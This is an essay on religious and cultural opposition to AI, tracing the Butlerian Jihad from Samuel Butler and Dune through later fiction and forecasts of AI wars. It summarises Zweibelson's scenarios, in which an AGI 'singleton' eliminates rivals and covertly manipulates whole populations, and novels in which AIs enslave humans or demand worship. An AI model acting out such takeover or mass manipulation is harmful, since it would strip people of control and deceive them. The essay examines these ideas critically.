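# The Butlerian Jihad and AI: religious movements that oppose, worship or use artificial intelligence, in fiction and in fact

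## What the Butlerian Jihad is in Dune, and where Herbert got it

The Butlerian Jihad is a war in the invented history behind *Dune*, the 1965 science fiction novel by the American writer Frank Herbert. The war ends some ten thousand years before the novel begins. In it, humans destroy their computers, robots and other "thinking machines", Herbert's term for machines that do the work of a human mind. Afterwards their religion forbids anyone to build another. *Jihad* is an Arabic word for struggle, and Herbert uses it in the narrower sense of a holy war.

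The phrase now also means any imagined mass revolt against artificial intelligence, and readers of AI news mostly meet it in that sense. *Butlerian Jihad*, an entry on a website that catalogues memes, links its spread to the arrival of image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E among online artists, and to a ban on AI-generated content in Reddit's Dune forum. By 2025, the entry says, social media users were pairing it with "clanker", an insult for robots borrowed from *Star Wars*. A meme catalogue is weak evidence of how many people use a phrase, but journalists use it too. *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, in Popular Science, says the Jihad feels more and more like a premonition. *Dune’s Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026), a Manila newspaper column prompted by the trailer for Denis Villeneuve's third Dune film, asks why Herbert's universe has no AI. The phrase also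 has opponents, such as the essayist James Poulos, who complains in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* that people have been asking him since 2021 when the real one will start.

### Samuel Butler's war on machinery

Critics usually trace the name to the English writer Samuel Butler. He was living in the back country of New Zealand when he sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, which printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* faster than any animal or plant could have. They often shrank as they improved, as clocks had shrunk into watches, and he saw the same pattern in vertebrate fossils. Every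 year people gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to do for machines one day what intellect had done for humanity, which meant that people were building their own successors.

Butler thought people would probably live better under the machines that succeeded them, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler still ends by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine of every sort. If readers object that this can't be done, he argues, they only prove that their servitude has already begun.

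In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that he wrote this letter before any other part of the novel. *Erewhon*, which he published anonymously in 1872, describes a traveller's stay in a remote country that had fought a civil war over machinery centuries before. A scholarly treatise, the Book of the Machines, had brought about the revolution, and Butler devotes three chapters to it. Its fictional author reasons that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so a new kind may arise again, and that the limited consciousness of present machines does not guarantee that future ones will be the same. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any machine then in existence. To the objection that machines will always be servants, he replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into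 the master". He concedes that people without any tools would die out within six weeks, so he asks his countrymen to destroy only as many machines as they can do without.

After that concession, the Erewhonians had to decide which machines to keep. They settled on abolishing every invention of the previous 271 years, a figure they reached after a long argument over whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which was ultimately banned. The fighting is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists won it by using every known improvement in weaponry and inventing several new weapons. They then burned the engineers' workshops and all the treatises on mechanics.

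Jokes like these make it hard to know how much of the argument Butler believed. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin. Butler denied this in a later preface and hinted that he was parodying the misuse of analogy in another man's book. He had also argued nearly the opposite. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a review of early writing about evolving machines, notes that Butler suggested in his essay *Lucubratio Ebria* that people and machines evolve together and that the partnership might increase human powers. Later writers mostly took up the darker view. The same review finds that the most prominent theme in the literature is the fear that machines will displace humans as the dominant intelligent species.

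The evidence that Herbert borrowed from Butler is circumstantial, but the shared name and plot make the debt hard to doubt. Herbert added religion. In *Erewhon*, a learned book wins the argument against machinery without any appeal to a god, and the parties haggle over a date. Two or three centuries later, the Erewhonians collect fragments of old machines for museums, much as English antiquarians studied the Druids. Tim O'Reilly's study *Frank Herbert* (1981) reproduces remarks in which Herbert said *Dune* began as an idea for a long novel about the "messianic convulsions" that seize human societies. A machine-breaking war fought by believers suited that idea.

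### What Herbert wrote

Herbert never tells the story of the Jihad. In his six Dune novels, published between 1965 and 1985, he mentions it only in a glossary entry, a few lines of an appendix and scattered remarks by characters who live at least ten thousand years later. *Dune notes*, a compilation on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, gathers most of these passages, which fill about two pages.

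The glossary of *Dune* defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G. (before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which controls travel between the stars). Its chief commandment survives in the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture shared by most of humanity in Herbert's future: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

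The wording of the commandment varies. In the novel's opening scene the young hero, Paul Atreides, recites it with "a man's mind" in place of "a human mind". He is speaking to a Reverend Mother, a senior member of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who develop extraordinary mental and physical powers through training and secretly manipulate politics. She tells him that the scripture should have forbidden a machine "to counterfeit a human mind". Her change shifts the offence slightly, because "likeness" covers any machine that works as a mind does, whereas a counterfeit is something people accept in place of the real thing.

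She has just told Paul that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Readers have put these lines at the top of Goodreads' *Frank Herbert's Dune Saga Collection Quotes*. Her explanation is the closest Herbert comes to giving a cause in the first book.

In an appendix on the religion of Dune, Herbert describes the Jihad as "two generations of chaos" in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and raised a new principle: "Man may not be replaced." The Orange Catholic Bible emerged from the upheaval. Two papers treat "jihad" here as more than an exotic synonym for war. *The Muslimness of Dune* (2021), a close reading of the appendix, treats it as a history of religions responding to technology, first to spaceflight and then to artificial intelligence. Herbert mixes in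 Christian, Buddhist, Hindu and Navajo material, but the paper interprets his narrative as mainly Muslim, and perhaps specifically Shi‘i. Syed Mustafa Ali's *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025) considers whether the Jihad could help to motivate a response to real AI from within Islamic culture.

The later novels add motives. Paul's son Leto II, who carries the memories of his ancestors, relives a sermon from the time of the Jihad in which a preacher cries that "humans must set their own guidelines". In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) Leto, by now a tyrant thousands of years old, says, "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines." He explains that people had set the machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make living judgments. In the last novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), Odrade, a leader of the Bene Gesserit, takes a colder view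 and calls the force that powered the Jihad "mob motivation".

None of this establishes who led the revolt, how the rebels won, or exactly what the machines had done. Herbert might have settled some of these questions. Willis McNelly, who compiled *The Dune Encyclopedia*, recalled that Herbert had agreed to his outline for a prequel about the Jihad, but they had mostly discussed it by telephone, and McNelly had no written notes from him when Herbert died in 1986. The published prequels, written long after Herbert's death by his son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, describe a robot empire that enslaves humanity.

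### A war on machines, or on the people who ruled with them

The record is so thin that it supports two accounts of the revolt. The rebels may have risen against machines that had come to dominate humanity, or against people who used machines to dominate everyone else.

The evidence that the Jihad was a war on machines begins with the commandment, which forbids a kind of machine but not kings or owners. The glossary lists conscious robots among the targets. A passage about a fencing machine in one of the later books refers to a time when an artificial intelligence "guided" humanity. Herbert also imagined machines as killers. In *God Emperor of Dune*, a woman named Siona has a vision of seeking machines that hunt the last humans in their burrows, but the vision is of a possible future, and Herbert never describes such a scene in the Jihad itself.

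*Dune notes* uses this silence to argue that the Jihad was not a robot uprising. Its best evidence is the slogan "Man may not be replaced", which fits workers and thinkers who have lost their place much better than people who had barely survived extermination. It also notes that Paul's sister Alia, who has ancestral memories of the period, longs for a "compliant" machine to advise her and thinks of machines as things one could never distrust. That would be an odd wish in someone who remembered being enslaved by one. The argument from "mob motivation", that people fighting for their lives need no mob to move them, is weaker because a desperate population can also form a mob.

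Outside the novels, Herbert fairly consistently blamed people. In a 1968 article for the *San Francisco Examiner*, quoted by O'Reilly, he looked back from the year 2068 on a bloody revolt at the turn of the century, in which crowds destroyed most computers and erased their data. They revolted because computer records, which had grown out of a national data centre, had been used "to harass and persecute" anyone whose views differed from the majority's. O'Reilly suggests that the Jihad may have come directly from this fear of computers in American life, though he admits that the article cannot prove it because it appeared some years after *Dune*. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers, Herbert wrote that the idea of computer intelligence one day defeating human intelligence was good drama but "ain't gonna happen". He said the tools were not at fault and questioned the power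 structures that had grown up around them.

Present-day readers often find the same complaint in the story. *The Voice* (2024), a paper about conversational AI that takes its title from a Bene Gesserit technique of vocal control, describes the Jihad as foreshadowing current worries about "unchecked AI development by unaccountable elites".

On balance, the passages support reading the Jihad as a war against people who used machines to rule others, but Leto's "machine-attitude" is a fault of the ruled as well as the rulers. In the Reverend Mother's version, people willingly surrender their judgment and are then enslaved. If that is what went wrong, destroying the machines removes the means of control but leaves the habit of obedience and the appetite for power, and Herbert built the rest of his universe on roughly that assumption.

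### What replaced the machines

After the Jihad, society needed calculation, navigation and administration as much as before, so it trained people to do them. Mentats are human computers who store vast amounts of data and work out probabilities for the nobles who employ them. The navigators of the Spacing Guild combine higher mathematics with melange, a drug found on a single desert planet, which gives them enough foresight to steer a ship safely between stars. The Bene Gesserit train in perception, persuasion and control of the body down to single nerves.

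Herbert shows that the Jihad brought real gains. "The Great Revolt took away a crutch," the Reverend Mother tells Paul, and it forced human minds to develop. O'Reilly calls the Jihad the birth agony of "a new science of the subjective". He contrasts the Jihad's heirs, who have learned to trust their own awareness, with a modern patient who believes the thermometer over his own discomfort.

The ban on thinking machines has harmful consequences throughout the books. An emperor and a few great noble houses rule the known universe under a feudal order that lasts ten thousand years. The penalty for making or owning a thinking machine is death. All long-distance travel depends on one guild, and the guild depends on one drug, so whoever controls the planet that produces the drug can coerce everyone else. Paul takes the throne this way. Religion also becomes a tool of government. Aldemir and Ataseven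 (2026) argue in *The Engineered Messiah* that the ban on artificial intelligence created a vacuum which "religious engineering" filled. The plot supports this. The Bene Gesserit plant prophecies among distant peoples for later use, and Paul uses one of them to gain power at the head of a second jihad, this time against human enemies.

Later generations both extend the ban and evade it. In *Dune Messiah* (1969) Paul proposes to father a child by artificial insemination, and the Reverend Mother recoils because the lessons of the Jihad forbid any act that treats human beings as breeding stock, though her own order has secretly run a human breeding programme for thousands of years. The Ixians, a people who live by selling advanced devices, keep building at the edge of what the commandment allows and sometimes beyond it. The machine-attitude also persists after the machines are gone. One official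 in the novels pays lip service to the Butlerian precepts but prefers statistics to individuals, and "his gods were Routine and Records".

### The terms of the real debate

Only some of the terms used in the current debate about AI fit these stories. *Superintelligence* means an AI more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Butler's imagined successors would qualify, but Herbert's thinking machines need not, since a modest computer could do most of what the Reverend Mother complains of if the wrong people controlled it. *AI risk* means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and also the debate about that possibility. The treatise in *Erewhon*, which expresses fear of what machines are turning into, is an early example.

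People who take the risk seriously disagree about the remedy. A *pause* is a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. *Restraint* is broader and covers any limit, by law or treaty, on how people build or use AI that stops short of rejecting the technology. It can include a permanent ban on one kind of system. A *sacred ban* applies whatever its costs and benefits, because its followers believe the act itself is wrong. The commandment in the Orange Catholic Bible is a sacred ban. The Erewhonian rule is severe but not sacred, because its makers reached the figure of 271 years by bargaining and could have agreed on a different one.

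In the real world, people bring religion into the argument over AI in four ways. Some writers seriously call for a sacred ban on building any machine in the likeness of a mind. Many churches and clergy ask for laws to restrain AI. Their opponents claim that restraint would serve the Antichrist, a deceiver who, in Christian teaching, gains power over the world before Christ returns. A few groups worship AI or use it to advance a faith they already have.

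## Stories and forecasts of religious conflict over thinking machines

The prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson fill in the history that Frank Herbert left almost blank. The first three, published between 2002 and 2004, turn the revolt into a literal war against a ruling AI. By then other writers had imagined mobs that destroy all learning and priesthoods that use machines to govern, and one AI researcher was predicting a real war over AI. In most of these works, the people who gain are those who decide what is forbidden or sacred.

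### Movements against machines

In the prequels, human conquerors called the Titans seize a complacent civilisation by exploiting its dependence on machines. They later lose control to Omnius, an AI they designed, which rules its planets through robots and human slaves. The story combines readers' two interpretations of Frank Herbert's hints about the Jihad, because people first use machines to enslave others and a machine then enslaves nearly everyone, but it is not evidence of what he had in mind.

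The war becomes a holy war after Erasmus, a robot that studies people by torturing and dissecting them, kills the infant son of its captive Serena Butler in front of her. The rebels make the child their first martyr and Serena their priestess. Iblis Ginjo, the slave leader who planned the first uprising, becomes Grand Patriarch and reduces Serena to a figurehead. Decades later, when people have tired of fighting, she provokes Omnius into killing her so that her death will revive their zeal. The human fleet eventually uses nuclear weapons to destroy every machine-held planet but one, killing all the human captives on the planets it destroys. The public goes on revering Ginjo as a martyr because it never learns how corrupt he was.

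The religious ban comes out of this war. Serena's great-grandniece Rayna survives a plague the machines spread and reports a vision of Serena, possibly a hallucination caused by fever. Her followers smash harmless devices and badly needed medical equipment but keep using spaceships. The prequels credit Rayna with the commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

Her successor is Manford Torondo, who lost his legs to the bomb that killed her. *Sisterhood of Dune (Excerpt)* (Anderson and Herbert, 2011) shows him eighty-three years after the last battle, hunting down a squadron of 25 derelict robot warships. His followers, the Butlerians, exchange the blessing "The mind of man is holy", which came to him in a vision, and he leaves a gilded icon of Rayna on a control panel before they blow the ships up. He won't salvage even the scrap metal, which he considers contaminated.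 He also refuses to distinguish dangerous technology from harmless technology, because he thinks one exception leads to another. But he often makes exceptions in practice, and because the rule has no stated limits, he decides who has broken it. He travels by spaceship, yet he objects when the school that trained his bodyguard keeps working robots for sword practice.

Torondo also needs enemies. Victories over dead fleets look good on film, but such fleets are getting hard to find, and he already expects to turn his followers towards "another necessary cleansing among the populations". His rival, the shipping magnate Josef Venport, profits by ignoring the rule. More than half of his fleet consists of refurbished machine ships.

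The two men clash in Reactor's *Dune* (2016), a short story by the same writers. The people of the planet Walgis have pledged to give up technology and are dying of a curable disease. Doctors load 100,000 doses of the cure onto one of Venport's ships. Torondo, who fears that accepting help would corrupt the survivors, tells the sick that God will heal them and orders his warships to open fire on the doctors. Venport had cut off trade with every planet that took the pledge, and he agreed to carry the medicine only after an adviser explained that it would improve his reputation. By the end he wants to crush the Butlerians whatever the consequences.

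Bookreporter's review of *Mentats of Dune*, a later novel in the series, calls it "a book of extremes, on both sides", and the description fits the short story too. Torondo is close to a caricature, and his followers act mostly out of love for him and hatred of machines that were destroyed before most of his followers were born.

In Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), survivors of a nuclear war that wrecked civilisation take revenge on the rulers, scientists and teachers they hold responsible. A monastic chronicle in the novel, quoted in Salvo's essay *Truth Preservers*, records their resolution to destroy the guilty, their works and even their names, and to "teach our children that the world is new". When opponents call them simpletons, they adopt the insult, name their movement the Simplification, and go on to kill anyone who can read.

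The Simplification has the zeal of a holy war but no scripture or clergy, and it enforces its belief by lynching. The Church opposes it. Leibowitz, a defence engineer, becomes a priest and founds a monastery. EBSCO's *A Canticle for Leibowitz by Walter M. Miller* describes how he organises "bookleggers" to smuggle books and others to memorise them. Miller helped bomb the abbey of Monte Cassino in the Second World War and later became a Catholic. FPRI's *A Canticle for Today* (2019) traces his obsession with preserving culture to his guilt over that raid.

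Centuries later, scholars and ambitious rulers use what the monks saved to rebuild science and then nuclear weapons, and another nuclear war follows. Miller therefore gives little support to either side. The Simplification delays the danger for more than a thousand years but brings on a dark age, and the monks' archive does not make the people who use it wiser. Miller's mob, like Torondo's, keeps adding to its list of enemies, whereas the machine-breakers in *Erewhon* spare machines from before a date they negotiated.

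### Religions that rule through machines

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951) contains no AI, but it shows clearly how a priesthood could govern through technology. A colony of scientists on the planet Terminus has nuclear power but no army, and its four neighbouring kingdoms have armies but have forgotten how nuclear power works. The colony's mayor, Salvor Hardin, supplies all four kingdoms with nuclear power and has local priests trained to treat running the equipment as a holy rite. Most of the priests believe in the religion, though the leaders who invented it do not.

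Hardin uses it when the regent of Anacreon, the strongest kingdom, sends a fleet against Terminus. The priests stop work and the capital goes dark. On the flagship, the attending priest curses the vessel, and the crew mutinies. The strike resembles a medieval interdict, in which a pope suspended church services to make a ruler obey. It works less well once other rulers know about it. Later in the book, neighbouring states keep the missionaries out, and a trader named Hober Mallow gives up on religion and makes his customers dependent on the goods themselves. On another planet, Askone, religion forbids nuclear devices altogether. A trader gets round the ban by selling an official a gold-making machine and then blackmailing him with a recording of the sale.

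In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), a religion develops without anyone planning it. People live alone in underground cells, and a global Machine meets all their needs. They have forgotten that human beings built it. In theory it is still a tool, and they carefully avoid the word "religion", but they pray to whichever part impresses them most: the plates on which they see one another's faces, the lifts, the mending apparatus, or the Book, which is the instruction manual (*The Machine Stops (8)*, HiLobrow's online reprint). Everyone must accept a minimum creed called "undenominational Mechanism" or risk Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface and death.

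A Central Committee announces the changes in doctrine, but Forster's narrator denies that the Committee caused them. By this time no one understands the Machine as a whole. The Machine shows no sign of wanting worship or anything else, and people worship it because they can't live without it. When it breaks down, the sudden silence alone kills thousands who have never been without its hum (HiLobrow, *The Machine Stops (10)*, 2015). No one wins in Forster's story, and it is closer than the prequels to the Reverend Mother's complaint in *Dune* that people willingly gave up their own thinking.

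In *Warhammer 40,000*, a British tabletop war game that Games Workshop first published in 1987, a priesthood called the Adeptus Mechanicus both worships a Machine God and forbids artificial intelligence. The priests are based on Mars and maintain the technology of a human empire in the far future. They treat repairs as ritual and replace their own flesh with mechanical parts. They call AI "abominable intelligence" and ban it because thinking machines once rebelled and nearly destroyed humanity. Although the ban is meant to protect people from machines, it leads the priests to replace AI with servitors, human beings whose minds they have largely erased before wiring them into machinery. The priesthood gains most from this arrangement, since the empire cannot run its ships or factories without the priests, much as travellers in *Dune* depend on the Spacing Guild.

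Christian fiction has long featured powers that meet people's needs and then demand their allegiance, such as the Antichrist in Vladimir Solovyov's tale. In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void*, published as a book in 1966, a year after *Dune*, a spaceship's artificial mind plays this role. The human brains that control a colony ship fail in deep space, and the crew must build a conscious machine to replace them or die. The new mind carries them to a habitable planet, where it tells them to decide how they will worship it. In the sequel, *The Jesus Incident* (1979), which Herbert wrote with the poet Bill Ransom, the machine is called Ship and threatens to end humanity unless people learn to worship properly. Morgan Oakes, the colony's chaplain-psychiatrist, governs in Ship's name but privately doubts that Ship is a god.

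Herbert wrote the most famous commandment against thinking machines, but at almost the same time he wrote a novel whose characters survive only by building such a machine, so it would be a mistake to treat the commandment as his own advice.

### Hugo de Garis's forecast

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who ran projects to build "artificial brains" in Japan, the United States and China, presents his war as something that will probably happen. By 1989 he was writing about the politics of superhuman machines in an article, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). The full scenario is in a book-length text, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001). "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect of godlike power, far beyond what "superintelligence" ordinarily means.

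De Garis begins his forecast by comparing the speeds of brains and future computers, most briefly in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 signals a second, so the brain performs at most about 10¹⁶ operations a second. De Garis expected engineers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. A handheld device built that way could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. He accepts that speed is not intelligence and relies on neuroscience for the design.

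He then divides humanity into two camps. Cosmists want to build artilects. Many of them will treat the work as a "scientist's religion" and value one artilect above all of humanity. Terrans oppose building artilects because one might come to see people as pests, and the risk is zero only if none is ever built. Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, are a possible third group, but he expects Terrans to treat them as Cosmists.

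He considers several compromises and rejects them all. He argues that no one can guarantee the machines' good behaviour in advance, because no one can predict a mind so complex. Merging with the machines would keep the peace only if everyone upgraded at the same rate. A legal limit on machine intelligence would have to survive military rivalry between the United States and China, and a country whose wealth depended on robots, such as Japan, might refuse to accept it. Even if every country accepted it, committed Cosmists would carry on in secret. Terrans must also act before artilects exist to defend themselves, and Cosmists will foresee this and arm themselves in advance.

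In the 2001 version, the war builds up over most of a century. Household robots improve each year until their owners become uneasy. Priests preach against the robots, and vigilantes attack the companies that make them. A disaster, perhaps a poisoning by a domestic robot or a failure of military machines, then turns the public against the machines, and the United Nations tries to impose a ban. The Cosmists respond by founding a secret colony on an asteroid, which de Garis suggests they might disguise as a religious order that mines for a living. The Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, and the colonists reply with a weapon of their own. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans instead seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists, who have prepared for the attack.

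De Garis estimates the death toll by extrapolating from past wars. His chart shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and he extends the trend to billions for a war late in this century. He calls this "gigadeath".

This last step is the weakest. Three wars do not establish a trend, and the choice of wars matters. Historians usually put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars several times higher than de Garis does, and his chart leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 million people or more in the mid-nineteenth century. Either correction flattens the line. Weapons have become far more destructive since 1945, yet no war since then has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. De Garis's totals are also inconsistent. He gives about 300 million political deaths for the twentieth century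 in the 2008 paper and about 200 million in an essay on the same theme, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*. The chart gives no reason to expect billions of deaths, though they are physically possible in a war with advanced weapons.

De Garis's account of public opinion conflicts with his plot. He used to ask lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger. He expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did, and he took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are unlikely to be representative of the public, and in the same book he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans and that probably every government will follow. By the time the fighting starts, the Cosmists are a few hundred people on an asteroid. Gigadeath then depends on their inventing a weapon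 that can threaten the whole earth. He admits that everything from that point on is speculation, although his introduction calls the war "almost certain".

The technical forecast has not held up well either. Ordinary computer memory in 2020 still used far more than one atom per bit, and today's AI systems were built by training large networks on data, with little help from the detailed brain map he was waiting for. He was right that the question would pass from specialists to the public, and that military rivalry would make limits hard to agree.

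De Garis is open about his mixed motives. He describes himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist, says he wrote the book to start a debate, and mentions that he helped found a film company called Artilect Productions.

### Zweibelson's last war

Zweibelson (2026) makes a more recent forecast in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press. He argues that existing military theory cannot cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for superintelligence, and proposes "techno-eschatology" instead. Eschatology is teaching about the end of history and what follows it. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had called a philosophy of war "eschatological" if it held that history leads to one final battle that ends all war, such as Armageddon or the Marxist world revolution. In Zweibelson's version, AGI brings history to that point.

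Zweibelson reasons that the first country to build AGI gains a lead that no other weapon can offset. A rival that expects this might therefore launch a nuclear attack first. Once AGI exists, it may become a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes all the highest decisions, and a singleton would try to eliminate any competitor. The resulting war could be what Zweibelson calls phantasmal, an attack on a population's shared sense of reality that its victims might never notice. In one of his scenarios, 80% of Taiwan's citizens suddenly stop wanting to resist China, and most of those who still want to resist rarely use computers. In another, American and Chinese systems destroy each other in 2030 and set humanity back to the seventeenth century within hours.

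Zweibelson writes mainly about competition between states. He mentions the Islamic State and al-Qaeda as groups with apocalyptic aims, but gives churches no role. His closest parallel to the Butlerian Jihad is a revolt by "neo-Luddites", who turn to violence to stop AI before a singleton takes over. He expects them to lose, perhaps without realising that they have lost.

Zweibelson's assumption that AI would improve quickly has held up so far. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many fields, he cites 26% for an earlier OpenAI model and 44.4% as the record when he wrote, and later models have scored higher. Rapid progress does not establish the rest of his argument, though. He concedes that a lead of three to six months might be too short to matter, which leaves room for several competing systems and no singleton. He also notes that AGI projects need large data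 centres, advanced chips and a great deal of power, which may make them visible enough for governments to detect them and enforce a treaty. If he is right, the final battle is avoidable. No observation could count against the theory of phantasmal war, because its victims cannot tell that it is happening.

The philosophy Zweibelson recommends also carries some danger, because a government that believes the next war will settle everything has little reason to hold back. He partly recognizes this, warning that fear of a Chinese victory could push democracies into risks they would otherwise avoid.

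### Motives and likelihood

Both forecasters describe how reasonable people could come to attack first. If each side expects the other's success to be permanent, thinks an early strike would work and cannot check a promise to stop, then attacking first may look like self-defence. The belief that everything is at stake can be religious or secular. Identifying these conditions is useful because it shows what would have to change. Reliable inspection, for example, would let each side check the other's promise to stop.

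The novels are useful in a similar way. Torondo's story prompts readers to ask what a movement's leaders will do when they run out of machines to destroy, and *Foundation* prompts them to ask who trains the priests. These incentives are possible, but their appearance in a novel isn't evidence of how common they are, since novelists need conflict and choose characters who will supply it.

People find a detailed forecast more believable, though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. The sceptic Michael Shermer objects that doomsday scenarios rest on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" (quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021, which disputes him). This is a weak argument against AI risk in general, because there may be many separate routes to a disaster, but it is a stronger argument against the forecast of a particular war. De Garis's main story needs engineers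 to come close to building artilects, an incident to turn the public, governments to agree on a ban, Cosmists to escape it, their colony to match the earth's weapons, and both sides to refuse to back down. If each of those six steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 26%, and nothing in his book supports a figure as high as 80% for most of them.

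De Garis replies that the details don't matter, because many different scenarios end in gigadeath. But nearly all of them require two hostile camps, each able to kill on a vast scale, and he has not shown that such camps will form. Yampolskiy mentions the predicted war as a possible extra risk of AI progress but adds no new evidence that it will happen. Any estimate of how likely the war is would have to start from what real believers, churches and governments do about AI.

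## The case for a sacred ban on thinking machines

Most people who want limits on AI point to harm it does or might do. A sacred ban needs a different argument, because it has to hold even if the machine is safe and useful. The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes one of the few sustained attempts at such an argument in *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, an essay he wrote for The Intrinsic Perspective when OpenAI's GPT-3 was among the best language models.

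Hoel starts from the failure of warnings about AI. Elon Musk had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he spent years urging people to slow AI down and that "nobody listened". Hoel thinks the warnings failed because the people giving them mostly liked AI and argued about it in terms of probability and utility. He first tries to show that their calculations settle nothing, and then offers the commandment from *Dune* as a replacement.

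### Expected deaths and imagined benefits

The sums are expected values, found by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Hoel takes his examples from Rob Reid, a science fiction writer and podcaster, who took the first from the astronomer Martin Rees. Before one particle collider experiment, prevailing estimates gave it a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. With about 6 billion people alive, that comes to 120 expected deaths. Reid asks how the world would treat an experiment that was certain to kill 120 random people, and Hoel agrees that nobody would fund it.

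Reid then applies the method to AI. If people could be 99.999% confident that a superintelligence would not destroy the world, the remaining risk would be one in 100,000. In a world of 7.5 billion people, that equals 75,000 expected deaths, about 25 times the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. At 99% confidence, the figure is 75 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

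Hoel objects that these deaths are hypothetical, so anyone can offset them with hypothetical lives. Perhaps the collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to faster-than-light travel, which would let humanity settle the stars and add trillions of lives. Even one trillion lives at those odds come to 1,000 expected lives, more than eight times the 120 deaths. AI also has what he calls "existential upside", since it might end poverty, or make nuclear war less likely by relieving the scarcity that nations fight over. Anyone can match each dystopia in the sum with a utopia, and since nobody knows the probabilities, he concludes that the equation is useless.

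He has a point about Reid's figures, which count only losses. A rule that counted only losses would forbid almost every new medicine. Expected value is also a poor guide when tiny probabilities are multiplied by enormous stakes, because the largest imagined stake decides the result. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

But two unknown quantities don't cancel just because both are unknown. Hoel's collider example also counts future people among the gains but only living people among the losses, even though extinction would prevent all future births. A one-in-50-million disaster is 20 times as likely as a one-in-a-billion breakthrough. If future people count on both sides, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the breakthrough adds more than 20 times as many lives as humanity would have had without it. Hoel could answer that millions of new planets would easily add that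 many, but he would then have to justify the one-in-a-billion estimate.

A reader commenting on the essay notes that any benefits of AI will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years, so humanity could wait a few centuries and give up very little, whereas no one can reverse an extinction. This is a better reply to Hoel than any adjustment to the odds, but the reader understates the drawbacks of waiting. People alive now would miss whatever cures AI might bring, and if AI would really prevent a nuclear war, the world would run that risk for as long as it waited. Suppose a century of preparation cut the chance that AI causes extinction from 5% to 1%, and going without AI for that century added one percentage point of extinction risk from other causes. Waiting would still lower the total risk by three percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the example shows which facts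 people could usefully argue about.

Hoel's argument also works best when the danger is remote, because an imagined utopia can offset a risk of one in 100,000. Some people who build AI now think the danger is far greater. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One engineer's opinion doesn't settle the odds, but if he is anywhere near right, a one-in-a-billion chance of utopia doesn't offset the danger, and defenders of AI have to show that the benefits are likely as well as large.

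A classical maxim of Islamic law holds that warding off harm takes priority over acquiring benefit. An article in Amaliah, an online magazine for Muslim women, applies the maxim to AI and uses it to defend cancelling an event over a "hallucinated poster". Under this maxim, an imagined paradise does not offset an equally large catastrophe. Someone still has to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, so the maxim supports strong restraint more easily than it supports a ban regardless of consequences.

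### The coin toss and the abomination

Hoel next asks readers to imagine tossing a biased coin, where winning cures one sick person and losing wipes out humanity. If the odds of winning are two trillion to one, the toss causes about 0.004 expected deaths among the people now alive and saves almost exactly one life, so on average it saves more lives than it takes. Hoel thinks most people would refuse at any odds because the toss just seems wrong. He also cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no odds would make it rational for a parent to bet a child's life for a quarter.

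Yet parents drive their children to buy ice cream, accepting a small risk of death for a pleasure worth little more than a quarter. If no odds could justify risking a child's life for so little, the drive would be wrong too. Searle's example probably offends people because the parent uses a child's life as a stake in a bet. The same intuition applies with some force to a company that knowingly gambles with everyone else's lives. But it gives no reason to forbid a thinking machine that endangers nobody, which a sacred ban must also forbid.

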